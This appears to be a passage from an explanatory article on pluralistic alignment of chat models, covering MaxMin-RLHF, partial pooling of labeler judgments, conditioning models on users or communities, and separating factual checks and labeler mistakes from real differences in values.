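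Researchers have begun to apply the idea to chat models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds a reward function for each labeler by mixing a few shared ones in different proportions, then selects a jury from them. This needs much less data than training a separate reward model for each labeler, but it is still a proof of concept.

Labelers with few judgments remain a problem. *PEBS* (2026) notes that the usual statistical remedy is partial pooling, which combines a person's own average with the pool's. In a simple version, the person's average gets a weight of n / (n + k), where n is the number of judgments and k is a constant. With a k of 20, that weight would be 20% for someone with 5 judgments and 90% for someone with 180. Predicting individual users' preferences is still difficult. *PEBS* cites a 2026 test on which the best of the leading reward models scored 75.9%.

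### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF groups labelers by their choices, so it doesn't need their demographics. It starts with several reward models and assigns each labeler to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned labelers' choices and repeats both steps until the groups settle. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chat model to raise that reward.

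In the researchers' tests, the method sorted all the simulated labelers correctly within four rounds. They had GPT-4 compare the tuned models' answers with the original model's from each group's point of view. On one dataset, the MaxMin model won 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. A model trained with a single reward model on a 10:1 pool won 55.1% for the majority but 45.1% for the minority. Each test used 50 prompts, so any one figure could be off by several points, but the minority did worse on all three datasets.

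In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated labelers wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones that suited both groups. There may be no such compromise if one group wants a model to recommend obeying one's parents and another wants it to recommend ignoring them.

*MPO* (2025) lists the practical drawbacks: unstable training, several reward models to train, and reinforcement learning that takes a lot of compute. Comparing groups' scores is also difficult because reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score from group 2's reward model would make group 2 look better off without changing that reward model's predictions. A developer must therefore choose a common starting point, such as each group's average score for the original model's answers. Group size also has no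 effect, so a cluster of three eccentric labelers could influence the model as much as a cluster of 3,000.

### Conditioning on a community or user

A conditioned model adjusts its answers using information about the person it is answering, such as their country, a description of their values, or some of their past choices. A developer can put this information in an existing model's prompt or train a model on judgments labeled with it. Datasets such as PRISM make such training possible because they link each rating to the participant who gave it.

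The main risk is that the model changes its answer without getting closer to what the group wants. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) recommend comparing the model's answers, with and without the added information, to those of real members of the group. They also recommend including questions that different groups answer the same way. If Bangladeshis and Filipinos give the same advice about a late bus, a model that answers the two groups differently is probably relying on a stereotype. Only 29 of the 70 works they surveyed specified both a goal and an identifiable human population for judging success.

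Narrower groups can make the information more relevant, but they leave less data for each group. If a developer divides 1,000 people by five age bands, two sexes and four religions, the average group has 25 members. If half of such a group prefers an answer, that estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

One way to account for missing people is to simulate them. In *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues had a language model invent several perspectives for each demographic group in a country, predict each perspective's answers to poll questions, and combine the predictions. Across four models, the estimates were 8% to 26% closer to real polls than those of an earlier method. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by population, though population weights should have done better if the simulated groups and their estimated sizes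 had been accurate. The researchers found that errors tended to be larger for the groups with more weight, so the method isn't yet a reliable substitute for asking people.

A model can also learn from a few of the user's own choices instead of guessing from a demographic label. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a way to do this without records of which labeler made which judgment, which would ease the privacy problem. However, the researchers tested it on control tasks, not on chat models.

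### Facts and serious harm

Some disagreements seem unsuited to all of these methods. If labelers disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, averaging could make a model hedge about a settled question, and conditioning could make it tell people whatever their group already believes. A model also shouldn't adapt to the preferences of someone who wants help building a weapon. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes labeling mistakes from questions with no single correct preference. Its remedies for fluent but wrong answers include fact-checking and expert labels.

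This is a good reason to limit personalization, but it doesn't justify using a single score, because ordinary RLHF already rewards the answer most raters prefer, even on questions of fact. If answer A in the invented example were true and B were a popular myth, training on the 70/30 pool would teach the model the myth. Developers therefore need to check facts separately, however they combine preferences.

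Developers can also separate the facts in an answer from the way it addresses people's concerns. Wu, Chen and colleagues point out that attitudes to vaccination vary with trust in institutions, religious beliefs and experience even where the medical evidence is clear. A model could give everyone the same evidence but discuss side effects with one person and religious objections with another. To do this, a developer could first reject answers that fail a factual or safety check, much as LaMDA's safety filter did, and then use a group's preferences to choose among the rest.

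Deciding which questions that check should cover is difficult. Experts can disagree too, as OpenAI's clinicians did about answers to people in distress, and a company could call a question factual just to avoid an argument. Publishing the excluded topics, with reasons, would let outsiders challenge those decisions.

Developers also need to know whether labelers really disagree or have just made mistakes. Suppose three labelers would all give the same yes-or-no answer after reading carefully, but each misreads one item in ten. They would still split on 27% of items. A majority vote would be right on 97% of items, so voting corrects mistakes well, though it handles differences in values badly. Removing careless labelers won't neatly separate mistakes from real disagreement, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that labelers' inconsistency varies by degree, with no clear line between good and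 bad labelers. A better check is to ask the same people about the same items a few weeks later. Most accidental misreadings should disappear, leaving the differences in values.
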